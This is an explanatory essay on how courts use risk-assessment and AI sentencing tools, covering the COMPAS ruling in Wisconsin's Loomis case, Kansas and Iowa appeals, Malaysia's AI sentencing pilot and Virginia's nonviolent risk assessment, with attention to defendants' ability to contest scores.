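On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner*, the case about the confidential section of a presentence report. Northpointe, the company that then sold COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, called the comparison with *Gardner* imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. That copy listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times before and returned to custody five or more times while on parole. Loomis could check those answers and argue that other information showed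 the scores to be wrong.

This reasoning covers errors in the inputs but not the other objections a defendant might raise. If Loomis had returned to custody only twice, he could have corrected the answer, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether the correction lowered any of his three risk scores. Correct answers also would not show whether the formula predicts well. The court acknowledged that Wisconsin had not finished testing COMPAS on its own population and that the evidence from elsewhere conflicted. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same system concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although the tool's violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

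The court accepted part of the second claim, about individual sentencing. Bradley agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk people. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. It also expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. The court concluded that a sentence remains individual as long as the score does not determine it and the judge is willing to disregard a score that does not fit the defendant.

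Because the method was secret, the two sides also could not agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis believed that the software treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared men with men and women with women. The court rejected Loomis's claim on either account because it thought that considering sex made the scores more accurate. It added that Loomis had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that the sentencing judge relied on his sex. The court did not decide whether COMPAS violated the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not argued that it did.

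### The limits and the written warnings

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but restricted its use. They may not use the risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS risk assessment must list these limits and give judges five warnings:

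- The owner of COMPAS has kept its weights and scoring method secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not validated it locally, and its accuracy needs constant monitoring.
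- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *State v. Loomis*, predicted that these warnings would do little to change how judges treat the scores. The table compares its criticisms with the court's reasoning.

| Question | The court's reasoning | The comment's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| How much should a judge discount the score? | Judges who know the concerns can decide what weight to give it. The court would not rule on the reliability of any particular study. | The phrase "raised questions" understates the research and does not tell judges how large a discount to apply. |
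| Can judges evaluate the tool? | Knowing its limitations will help them to assess its accuracy. | They cannot see the method, and most are unlikely to understand it. |
| Will judges resist a score they doubt? | They have discretion to disregard it and must give independent reasons for the sentence. | Official bodies promote these tools, and people tend to stay close to a number they have seen even when it is weak evidence. |

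The first criticism is the most convincing. The comment cites an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed that analysis, and the court had reason to be wary of taking sides. But a judge who reads only that studies have "raised questions" cannot tell whether a high score is slightly doubtful or nearly worthless. The point about resisting a number is less well supported, because it rests on general research into decision-making, not on a test of judges who had read Wisconsin's warnings.

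According to the comment, courts would do better to exclude tools with secret methods, or to restrict them until more studies exist. Either policy would help defendants more than the warnings do. A defence lawyer can quote the warnings at a hearing, but they are addressed to the judge and do not entitle the defendant to more information.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the court's opinion but would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would have given defendants a reasoned answer and appeal courts something to review. Lawyers for both sides had been unable to answer many of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, so she also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. A defendant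 would probably struggle to prove which of these a judge had done.

### Whether the score affected Loomis's sentence

The court upheld the sentence because it found that the scores had not determined it. At the later hearing, the sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence if the report had not mentioned COMPAS. Bradley accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the assessment "little or no weight." The transcript partly supports this, since the judge had discussed the gravity of the offence and Loomis's record at length. Loomis's lawyer also told the court that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never referred to COMPAS.

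But the finding relies heavily on the judge's own account, which he gave while defending the sentence against a challenge. At sentencing, he named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, but he later described the scores as reinforcing what the other factors suggested. He also compared the sentence only with the one he would have given without a score. He did not say what he would have done with a low score, which is the comparison that matters to a defendant who believes the tool has rated him wrongly.

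The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. Declining a case is not the same as endorsing the ruling, so courts in other states can still disagree with it.

### Kansas: one lawyer gets a cover page, another gets a hearing

The effect of the LSI-R is much easier to see in Kansas, where the score works as a cut-off. Under state law, a judge may place a felony offender on probation with community corrections, which is stricter than ordinary supervision by court officers, only if the tool rates the offender as at least a moderate risk. The judge does not have to choose community corrections for an offender who meets that threshold.

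Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the state's sentencing guidelines called for probation. He scored as high risk on the LSI-R. His lawyer objected that Walls had only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked to see the completed assessment. The defence received the cover page, which gave numbers under general headings. A state law entitled the lawyer to "diagnostic reports," but the trial judge held that only a medical provider could produce one. The judge then placed Walls with community corrections because of the score.

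In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), three judges of the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence. They held that the law required the trial judge to share Walls's LSI-R risk assessment because it was part of the presentence report. They also found a due process violation, because state law required the judge to rely on the LSI-R when sentencing Walls, and he could not challenge its accuracy without seeing it. The court ordered a new sentencing hearing and told the trial judge to give the defence the questions, the answers and the points for each item.

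The Kansas defendant received more than Loomis, who had a list of answers but no points. He also received what Malenchik had asked for, and his score came from the same tool as Malenchik's. One difference is that Kansas had made the score a legal condition of the stricter supervision, so the court did not have to guess whether the score mattered. In Indiana and Wisconsin, the sentencing judges could point to other reasons for the sentence, and the appeal courts accepted them.

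The Kansas Court of Appeals gave Walls a chance to dispute his score but did not find that the score was wrong. It excluded proprietary material from its order because Walls had not requested any, so it did not decide whether a defendant's rights override a vendor's trade secrets. The court also left the decision unpublished, which weakens it as precedent.

Four years later, Khamry Stone was able to dispute her scoring in court. She had pleaded no contest to drug possession and trespass and received probation, with a 13-month prison term to serve if she broke its conditions. She objected to being placed with community corrections, arguing that the LSI-R questions were not standardised and that the officer had scored several of them wrongly. The trial judge discussed the scoring at length with her lawyer, then rejected the objection.

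In *State v. Stone* (2021), the Kansas Court of Appeals upheld that decision. Stone's score was 37 and the cut-off was 23, so a small correction would not have helped her. Her lawyer called no witness who knew how to score the LSI-R and did not propose an alternative total. The trial judge said that the lawyer had misunderstood the scoring system and that accepting his arguments would have raised the score further. On appeal, the defence did not explain what the officer had done wrong, and the appeals court treated the point as abandoned.

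Stone had most of what Walls lacked. She knew enough about the assessment to dispute individual items, and the judge gave her a hearing and explained the ruling. But she needed someone who could recalculate the score. Public defenders with many clients may not know how many points each answer is worth, or have the money to hire an expert who does. The case is weak evidence that judges dismiss such objections without considering them, because this judge had good grounds for rejecting Stone's.

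### Iowa: no objection, no ruling

In December 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court declined three times to decide whether risk scores at sentencing violate due process, because the defendant in each case had not raised the issue with the sentencing judge. This was an ordinary application of the rule that appeal courts usually refuse to consider complaints the trial judge never had the chance to address. Even so, in a post that appears in the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018), the law professor Doug Berman described the court as dodging the question.

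The Iowa Supreme Court explained the rule most fully in *State v. Gordon* (2018), which involved a man whose file contained scores from two tools for assessing sexual offenders. It applied the same reasoning in *State v. Buesing* (2018) to a defendant with consecutive prison terms for theft.

Montez Guise's case shows how the rule can hurt a defendant. He pleaded guilty to burglary after breaking into his former girlfriend's home, and the prosecution agreed to recommend probation with a suspended ten-year sentence. His presentence report contained one sentence about a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that he should be supervised "at an intensive level." His lawyer corrected a different part of the report and told the judge she could rely on the rest. The judge rejected the plea agreement, citing his risk level as a reason, and sent him to prison for up to ten years.

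A recommendation about how closely to supervise Guise became a reason to imprison him, which is odd on its face. The judge was also concerned that Guise had broken the conditions of his release while awaiting sentence. But her stated reason was stronger evidence than in *Loomis* that the tool had influenced the sentence, and the court never ruled on that question. Justice Wiggins (2018), in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise*, held that Guise had raised his due process claim too late. The lower appeal court had ruled in Guise's favour because it found no legislative authority for using the tool at sentencing, but Justice Wiggins's court set that ruling aside because Guise had not made that argument.

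Guise tried to avoid the rule by claiming that his lawyer had been ineffective. The court said that the record was too thin to decide this and that he could bring separate proceedings. Justice Brent Appel agreed, but he thought that a competent lawyer in 2017 should have known the standard criticisms of these tools. He also suggested that the lawyer, with a favourable plea agreement and only one line about the score, may have decided that "the less said the better." An objection would have drawn the judge's attention to the word "intensive." Defence lawyers face this choice whenever a report mentions a bad score only briefly, and under Iowa's rule a defendant whose lawyer stays silent cannot challenge the score on direct appeal.

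Eric Campbell, who had been resentenced for robbery and voluntary manslaughter, lost his due process claim because he, too, had failed to object. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) added that state law allows judges to consider risk assessments as "pertinent information." Ryan Allen did preserve an objection, arguing that his assessment counted his unemployment before prison even though he now had a job there. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld his sentence, finding that the judge had exercised proper discretion in considering the assessment. A new assessment could have addressed the outdated information, but the court did not require one.

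### Influence that leaves no record

A defendant has a better chance on appeal when the judge clearly relied on disputed material. In September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated a sentence in *State v. Horcasitas* because the judge had relied on an unreliable AI-generated video of the victim. The Wisconsin court did not find such reliance in Loomis's case. The video was not a risk score or a recommendation, so the Arizona decision does not settle how judges there may use either, and a higher court may still review it.

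Most sentences never reach an appeal court. Kansas generally bars appeals against felony sentences that fall within the guidelines or follow an approved plea agreement. Walls's sentence did both, and the Kansas Court of Appeals could hear his case only because he challenged the procedure rather than the sentence. Since most defendants plead guilty, such rules can exclude a large share of the cases in which a score played a part. The reported appeals are therefore a poor guide to how often scores are wrong or judges follow them.

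The cases that do reach appeal tend to involve judges who spoke openly about the score. Suppose two judges see the same high rating and each decides against probation because of it. One mentions the rating, and the other mentions only the defendant's record, which is also in the file. Only the first judge has given the defendant grounds for an appeal, even though the score had the same effect in both cases. Wisconsin requires judges to give independent reasons, but a judge who defers to COMPAS can meet that requirement by listing the seriousness of the offence and the criminal record, and an appeal court reading the transcript would see a properly explained sentence.

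## Malaysia's courts, where software recommends the sentence itself

In Malaysia, the software proposes a prison term or a fine, so anyone who knows the proposal can compare it with the sentence. An American appeal court, by contrast, often has to guess how much a "high risk" rating added to a sentence. Magistrates in Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, first used the system in February 2020. Neighbouring Sarawak took part in the same pilot, and courts in Peninsular Malaysia began using a version in July 2021. Both the proposal and the sentence are public in four cases. The court followed the proposal in two of them and imposed a higher sentence in the other two.

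### How past sentences become a suggested term

Sarawak Information Systems, a firm owned by the Sarawak state government, developed the software with the judiciary. The software has two names, the Artificial Intelligence Sentencing System and the Artificial Intelligence in Court System, according to the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025). The pilot covered drug possession and rape.

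On the first day, the magistrate entered the defendant's occupation, marital status, age, previous convictions and the weight of the drug, according to SAYS's *A Malaysian court just sentenced 2 drug accused using artificial intelligence*. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, gives much the same list for the Peninsular version and adds nationality. Liew's interview with Abang Iskandar, a Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* gives a third list, which includes gender and, strangely, past acquittals. The mention of acquittals may be a slip, since the other lists have a criminal record in that place. If the list is right, the software takes account of charges that courts rejected, which is close to the mistake that won the prisoner his case in *Townsend*.

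The software compares these entries with cases that courts in Sabah and Sarawak decided between 2014 and 2019, and produces a term or a range. The version used in Peninsular Malaysia also draws on cases from these two Borneo states, so a fine suggested in Kuala Lumpur reflects what courts in Borneo used to impose.

In January 2020, David Wong, then Chief Judge of the two states, promised that "we will disclose the algorithm in which the machine operates," according to The Sun's *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences*. The first contested judgment included some technical information, but so much was missing that Khong and Ho (2022), in their commentary on it, *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise what the system's basic components were. They discuss two standard methods. Linear regression would produce a number of months from a weighted sum, much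 like the American checklists, so a lawyer with the formula could work out how many months a wrongly entered conviction had added. Logistic regression would instead estimate the probability of an outcome, such as prison rather than a fine. Khong and Ho also investigate what the judgment could mean by a "recommended percentage." A magistrate might take a high percentage as a sign that the sentence is right for this defendant, when it may only describe how often courts did something similar in the past.

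The software's first two suggestions show why a defendant might want to see the formula. It suggested ten months for Denis Modili, who had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and nine months for Christopher Divingson Mainol, who had sixteen times as much (0.16 grams). Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence, which may explain the difference. But the software also took age into account, and Modili was 43 while Mainol was 26. If Modili's age added to his suggested term, his lawyer could have objected that a man of 43 does not deserve longer in prison than a younger man for the same offence, but the lawyer could not tell from the suggested term alone whether it had.

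A formula fitted to past sentences also repeats whatever was wrong with them. If magistrates punished unemployed defendants more harshly between 2014 and 2019, the software would tend to suggest harsher terms for unemployed defendants now. Chandran (2022) reports in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* that the developer removed race from the algorithm to address concerns about bias. The software still used nationality and occupation, either of which could partly stand in for race. Chandran also quotes a 2020 report in which the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, called the five years of data "somewhat limited."

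Much of what a defence lawyer says in mitigation has no obvious place among the entries. Modili had seven children, and none of the three lists mentions children, though the "socio-economic data" in the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) might include them. When the system reached the peninsula, the lawyer Kitson Foong was unsure whether it would account for family background or welfare reports on children, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysian Bar troubled over judges using AI for sentencing* (2021). Abang Iskandar accepted that the parameters may omit what is unique to a case, and said that a judge can then choose a different sentence.

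### What the defence can see and answer

The defence could see the recommendation at the first hearing because the court displayed it on its computers and on a huge screen in the courtroom, according to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*. Wong told reporters that defendants would learn of the suggested sentence before the judge decided, and could then change their plea. According to an earlier OpenGov Asia report, the courts would also tell defendants how the system worked, but were still writing the ground rules.

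This is better notice than many American defendants receive, but changing a plea is a poor way to challenge a recommendation. If the screen shows ten months because the magistrate entered someone else's conviction, the defendant needs a corrected entry and a new calculation. Pleading not guilty leads instead to a trial about whether he committed the offence, which may not be in dispute. None of the published accounts describes a procedure for rerunning the software. The magistrate can also exceed the recommendation. Modili's screen showed ten months and he received twelve, so a defendant who keeps a guilty plea because the number looks tolerable may get a longer sentence than he expected.

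Foong, by contrast, feared that defendants would contest the charges rather than plead guilty and receive harsh sentences, which would take up more of everyone's time. Severe suggestions could have that effect, but showing mild ones early could encourage guilty pleas, including from people with a reasonable defence.

The position on the peninsula is less clear. The Federal Court's Chief Registrar described the system as a guideline for the "internal use" of judges and magistrates, according to The Star's *AI sentencing guideline to be implemented this month in the peninsula* (2021). A magistrate could read that as permission to consult the software privately, which would leave the defence unable to respond before sentence. In one Kuala Lumpur case, the recommended range became public with the judgment, after the court had passed sentence, so it could help the defence only on appeal.

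The Blavatnik School of Government found no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings in Malaysia as of July 2026. Malaysia's data protection law covers commercial transactions and has exemptions for prosecutions and court judgments, so a defendant probably cannot use it to obtain the data behind a recommendation. The government expects to introduce an AI governance bill in the second half of 2026, but its published plans mention no provisions on criminal procedure. For now, whether a defendant sees the recommendation in time to challenge it seems to depend on the court's practice.

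### The constitutional objection

Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected to the use of the software before magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun passed sentence. He argued that "the Court should confine its mind to materials available in the court," and that the recommendation might affect her thinking. He also claimed that using the software violated the Federal Constitution, which The Star's *Coded justice* (2020) reported in its headline. Ismail later told Chandran that the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for AI in the courts. His constitutional argument probably rests on Article 5, which allows the state to take away a person's liberty only "in accordance with law." If no statute authorises the software, a prison term that it helped to determine is arguably not in accordance with law.

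The judiciary replied that the software only helps the judge, who remains free to reject its recommendation. Malaysia described the system to the United Nations human rights office as a "non-binding guideline for judges." This is a good answer to the charge that a machine passes sentence. It also helps answer the objection under Article 5, since judges have always looked at past sentences without a statute saying how to find them.

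It is a weaker answer to Ismail's point about materials in court. When a prosecutor cites an earlier case, the defence can read the judgment and argue that the facts were different. The software compares the defendant's case with earlier ones and gives the defence the result, but the defence may not be able to identify those earlier cases. Kakayun told Ismail that the system would use data based on both sides' arguments, but the reported entries are basic facts about the defendant and the offence, which leave out most of what a lawyer argues.

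Saving judges time may also hurt the defence. Abang Iskandar told Liew that both sides can submit files on past decisions and that reading them takes a judge at least an hour. He presented the software as a solution because it can process past cases in minutes. But defence lawyers submit those files to show that a similar offender received a lighter sentence. If judges read fewer of them because they have a recommendation, the defence loses one of its best ways to argue that the recommendation is too high.

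Wong said that lawyers were entitled to object to the tool, and that nobody would know whether it was constitutional until someone tested it in court. The High Court shortened the sentence of Ismail's client on appeal but did not explain why, so the case left no ruling on the objection.

### The Bar's complaint about consultation

The Malaysian Bar Council, which represents lawyers on the peninsula, objected when the system reached Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam in July 2021. Muhammad Rafique Rashid Ali, co-chair of its criminal law committee, told Free Malaysia Today that the council had not received the guideline and had lost the chance to pass on feedback from criminal lawyers. He feared that sentencing would become a "technical exercise."

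Sarawak Information Systems said it had consulted people while developing the software and had addressed some of their concerns. This may not contradict the Bar Council's statement, because the company was talking about the Borneo pilot and the Bar Council about the Peninsular launch. But Ismail, who practises in Sabah, said there had been no proper consultation there either.

The speed of the expansion supports the lawyers. The Borneo pilot covered drug possession and sexual offences, and the first Peninsular phase covered 20 offences, including assault, theft and traffic violations. The second was to cover 30, according to The Vibes' *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers*, and the third, starting in January 2022, was to extend to other offences in the courts' electronic system. Salim Bashir, a former president of the Bar, pointed out that some of the offences carry mandatory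 minimum jail terms and said these called for oral submissions. Practising lawyers could have warned the developers about problems like this before the launch. Consultation would also have given lawyers some idea of what to object to, though it would not have replaced a defendant's right to object in an individual case.

### The cases with a known recommendation

The figures for the four cases come from the Blavatnik School's summaries of judgments and from the New Straits Times report of the first day. RM stands for Malaysian ringgit.

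| Defendant | Offence | Software's suggestion | Sentence imposed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Modili (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced the sentence |
| Christopher Divingson Mainol (2020) | Possessing 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | None reported |
| Adrian Kheung Peng Yin (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
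| Sukerdi bin Damit (2025 appeal) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld the sentence |

Accounts disagree on whether Kakayun followed the software's recommendation in Modili's case. Chandran writes that the judge followed it for Ismail's client. But the Blavatnik School's summary of *Denis v Public Prosecutor* says the software suggested ten months and the magistrate imposed twelve, and it quotes the magistrate's reason for the increase. The New Straits Times reported the same two figures on the day. Kakayun therefore departed from the recommendation. Chandran does not name the client and may have confused Modili's case with that of Mainol, whom Ismail also represented and who did receive the suggested term.

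Kakayun did not simply copy the recommendation. She added two months, which she explained as a "clear message" to offenders and would-be offenders. But this reason concerned other people, so Modili could not have answered it by correcting an entry or describing his family. The Blavatnik School of Government does not give the term that the High Court substituted, but it describes the courts as departing from the recommendation twice, which suggests that the High Court did not restore the recommended ten months.

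The magistrate in Kheung's case also went higher, imposing a fine 80% above the top of the suggested range. Neither departure helped the defendant at first instance. These cases show that judges do use their power to reject a recommendation, which defenders of the system cite as a protection. But using it can leave a defendant worse off than following the recommendation would have.

In *Sukerdi bin Damit*, the defendant argued on appeal that the recommended ten months were excessive. The High Court in Sandakan, a city in Sabah, found that the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. In the passage the Blavatnik School quotes, the court approves the magistrate's reasoning but does not mention the software, although the School presents the case as judicial support for the software's proposals. The court reviewed how the magistrate reached the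 sentence, not whether the recommendation was sound, so a defendant whose magistrate has cited the usual principles would find it hard to win by challenging the recommended sentence, much as Loomis did in Wisconsin.

### Following a third of recommendations

The only wider figure comes from the Khazanah Research Institute's analysis of rape and drug possession cases in Sabah and Sarawak. Chandran reports that the analysis found judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases. Some judges gave shorter sentences because of mitigating factors, while others gave longer ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent.

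Chandran's article does not give the number of cases the institute examined, or how many departures increased the sentence and how many reduced it. If there were only six cases, one different decision would have changed the rate from a third to a half or a sixth. The split would show whether mitigation regularly brings sentences down, which would be a much better sign for defendants than the overall rate.

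Even on a large sample, an agreement rate of one third would not prove that the software has little influence. Virginia's rate may be much higher partly because the two systems express their output differently. A judge who imposes 11 months has departed from a suggestion of 10 months but agreed with a range of 8 to 12. A suggested number can also draw a judge's sentence closer to it even when the judge departs from it, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments. Without the software, Kakayun might have given Modili the same 12 months, or 6, or 18.

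Ismail believes the influence is strong. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran, adding that young magistrates might accept its suggestion without question and that many lawyers would not challenge it. Malaysia has no mandatory AI training for judges, which makes the worry more plausible. The Khazanah figure is some evidence against his view, since magistrates who never questioned the software would not depart from it so often. But Chandran does not give separate figures for inexperienced magistrates, the group Ismail had in mind, and they may behave differently from the rest.

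The individual cases cannot settle the matter either. Modili and Mainol were sentenced in front of the Chief Justice of Malaysia, the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak and the press, an unusual audience for a magistrate. Reports disagree on how many cases the court heard that day. The New Straits Times describes two, while Chee (2020), in *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance*, counts four hearings and two defendants sentenced. Kheung's and Damit's cases are known because their judgments were published, which is rare for routine drug sentences in magistrates' courts.

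The judiciary may already have better evidence. In Sabah and Sarawak, the software is part of the courts' electronic case system, which keeps an activity log. If the log includes the recommendations, the courts could publish how often judges depart from them, in which direction and by how much.

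## How judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania used sentencing risk tools

Virginia records a risk score, a recommendation and the sentence for most eligible drug and property offenders. Malaysia's courts could publish the same kind of record. Virginia judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, but the recommendations still changed some sentences. In Pennsylvania, nearly all the judges who agreed to an interview ignored the state's tool, and some did not know it existed.

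### Virginia's points and cut-off

Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment is a form that accompanies the sentencing guidelines worksheets in drug, fraud and larceny cases. It applies only when the guidelines recommend jail or prison, according to *Risk Assessment*, an evaluation of the tool. It excludes anyone with a current or earlier conviction for a violent felony, and anyone who sold an ounce or more of cocaine. The state tried the form in a few courts before adopting it statewide in 2002.

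Each answer adds points. The version in use by 2016 counted the offender's age, sex, prior adult felony convictions, prior incarcerations, and whether they were under legal restraint at the time of the offence. For drug offenders, the form replaced legal restraint with arrest or confinement in the previous year, and added any juvenile record. The sentencing commission wanted a low-risk group in which about 85% of people would avoid a new felony conviction for three years after release.

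If the total is below the cut-off, the form recommends an alternative punishment. The judge can choose the alternative or impose the jail or prison term that the guidelines recommended. If the total is above the cut-off, the guidelines' recommendation stands, so the form never recommends more punishment than the guidelines do.

*Assessing Risk* points out that Virginia publishes its instrument and does not rely on proprietary software. A defence lawyer can therefore check this score more easily than Loomis's lawyer could check COMPAS.

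Defendants have less protection when the judge rejects a recommendation for diversion. Virginia asks judges to explain departures from the guidelines, but a judge who imposes either the alternative or the original term is counted as following them. A judge can therefore send a low-risk defendant to prison without writing down why. Because both sentences count as agreement, the commission's high agreement rate does not measure how often judges followed a recommendation for diversion.

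### Defendants on either side of the cut-off

The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac tested whether the recommendation influenced sentences by comparing defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups probably have similar records and prospects, but only the lower-scoring group is recommended for diversion. If defendants just above the cut-off receive clearly harsher sentences, the recommendation is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

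The comparison would fail if officers or prosecutors adjusted the points to bring favoured defendants below the cutoff, because the two groups would then differ in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac therefore plotted the distribution of scores. They also compared defendants on each side of the cutoff by race, sex, age, offence, earlier convictions and the sentence the guidelines recommended.

In the two years after the form was introduced, defendants just above the cut-off received sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article. The average sentence in the sample was 10.7 months. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anything from a few days to more than three months. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that sentences were about 23% shorter just below the cut-off.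 They also found that defendants just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison.

Based on these figures, about six of every 100 defendants just above the cut-off were probably incarcerated because they narrowly missed the recommendation. If a lawyer gets a wrongly recorded conviction removed and this brings the client under the cut-off, the client's chance of incarceration should fall by about six percentage points.

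Judges also cannot have been following the form automatically, or incarceration would have jumped by far more than 6 points at the cut-off. But 6 points is an average, so every judge may have leaned slightly towards the recommendation, or a few may have followed it closely while the rest ignored it.

### Before and after the form arrived

The cut-off comparison cannot show whether the tool made sentencing harsher or more lenient overall, because everyone in it had a score. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences in the two years before the form was introduced with those in the two years after. Sentencing might have changed for unrelated reasons, so they compared the change for eligible defendants with the change for people whose felonies did not qualify for a score.

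Virginia's risk assessment form had almost no net effect on sentencing. Among about 64,600 defendants, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the incarceration rate for eligible defendants rose by 1 percentage point relative to the others, from about 79%, and that their sentences grew by 0.2 months. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The working paper also found almost no net effect. Reoffending did not fall either. Virginia had adopted the form to keep low-risk people out of prison, so it did not work by the state's own standard.

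The two results are consistent if judges became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, and the records suggest they did. Before the form existed, judges already gave longer sentences to people whose characteristics would have earned them a higher score. The form made the link between predicted score and sentence about a quarter steeper.

This gives a defendant above the cut-off something to contest, even though the worksheet recommends no increase for anyone. In comments to researchers, one Virginia judge supported the tool because it lowers incarceration recommendations and does not raise them. But a judge who sees that a defendant did not qualify as low risk may treat that as a reason for prison, and the averages suggest that some judges did.

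In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as also happened after Kentucky's bail reform. They take this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. Judges may also have learned from experience which scores to trust, which would be closer to reviewing the scores than to ignoring them.

Virginia introduced a separate risk assessment for sex offenders at around the same time. It worked in the opposite direction, raising the top of the recommended range for defendants who scored above a cut-off. In the working paper, defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Yet sentences for sex offenders as a whole fell after Virginia adopted the tool.

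Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, a defence they could point to if a defendant they released reoffended. Judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend harms a judge more than imprisoning someone who would not have. The explanation is speculative, but it would mean that scores can influence judges for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A judge may already think a defendant is safe to release and need only an official document to support the decision. A defendant whose score is wrongly high lacks that support, even if the judge doubts the score.

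### How often judges agreed with the form

*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that judges in Stevenson and Doleac's data overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. Garrett and Monahan (2018), in *Judging Risk*, found similar rates in Virginia's data for the 2016 fiscal year, when courts were using a revised form.

| Result on the form, 2016 | Defendants | Received an alternative sentence |
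|---|---|---|
| Low risk, diversion recommended | 3,396 | 42% |
| Higher risk, diversion not recommended | about 4,000 | 23% |
| No form on file | about 1,000 | 40% |

Among defendants with a form on file, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 61% of cases. A court that diverted the same share of people by lottery would have matched it in about 52% of cases, because most defendants did not qualify for an alternative and most did not get one. The agreement rate therefore provides very little evidence about whether judges read the form.

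The 19-point difference between low and higher scorers also overstates the form's influence. Low scorers tend to have shorter records, and judges would have treated many of them more leniently even without a recommendation. The 6-point gap at the cut-off is better evidence because people just above and just below it are nearly alike, although it measures incarceration rather than alternative sentences.

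Many defendants with no form on file, and so no recorded score in their favour, received alternative sentences. They did so almost as often as defendants recommended for diversion. Officers may have skipped the form when the two sides had already agreed on probation, or the judge may have seen a form that never reached the commission.

Garrett and Monahan found that the alternative sentence was often time in a local jail instead of a state prison. Almost half of the people who received an alternative in 2016 served some time in jail, so the 42% figure overstates how many low-risk defendants stayed out of custody. Their jail terms were still much shorter than the usual prison term. They lasted a year or less, while the median prison term for these offences was 30 months.

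Courts and judges varied widely around the statewide averages. Across Virginia's 31 judicial circuits, the share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative ranged from 22% to 67%. Among individual judges, it ranged from 7% to 85%. Some judges gave no alternatives to higher-risk defendants, while at least one gave them to 60%.

No risk score could therefore make a defendant before the least generous judge as well off as a low-risk defendant before the most generous one. Some of the extremes may come from judges with few eligible cases, and courts see different kinds of offenders. Even so, this much variation would be unlikely if judges across the state deferred to the same tool. The variation also means that successfully correcting a score helps a defendant much more in some courtrooms than in others.

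### Who did better or worse than others with the same score

Stevenson and Doleac then asked which defendants received longer or shorter sentences than others with the same score. The table shows their published estimates as approximate percentages. Each row compares defendants with and without one characteristic, holding the other four constant.

| Defendant | Sentence compared with others who had the same score | After also matching the guidelines recommendation, the judge and a second risk prediction |
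|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter, possibly chance | 7% shorter |
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |

Judges gave younger defendants shorter sentences than older defendants with the same risk score. Criminal record could account for some of this difference, because youth adds points and a man of 20 will usually have a shorter record than a man of 45 with the same total. But the difference hardly shrinks among defendants for whom the guidelines, which already take the record into account, recommended the same sentence. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges, and the prosecutors who bargain with defendants, treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame.

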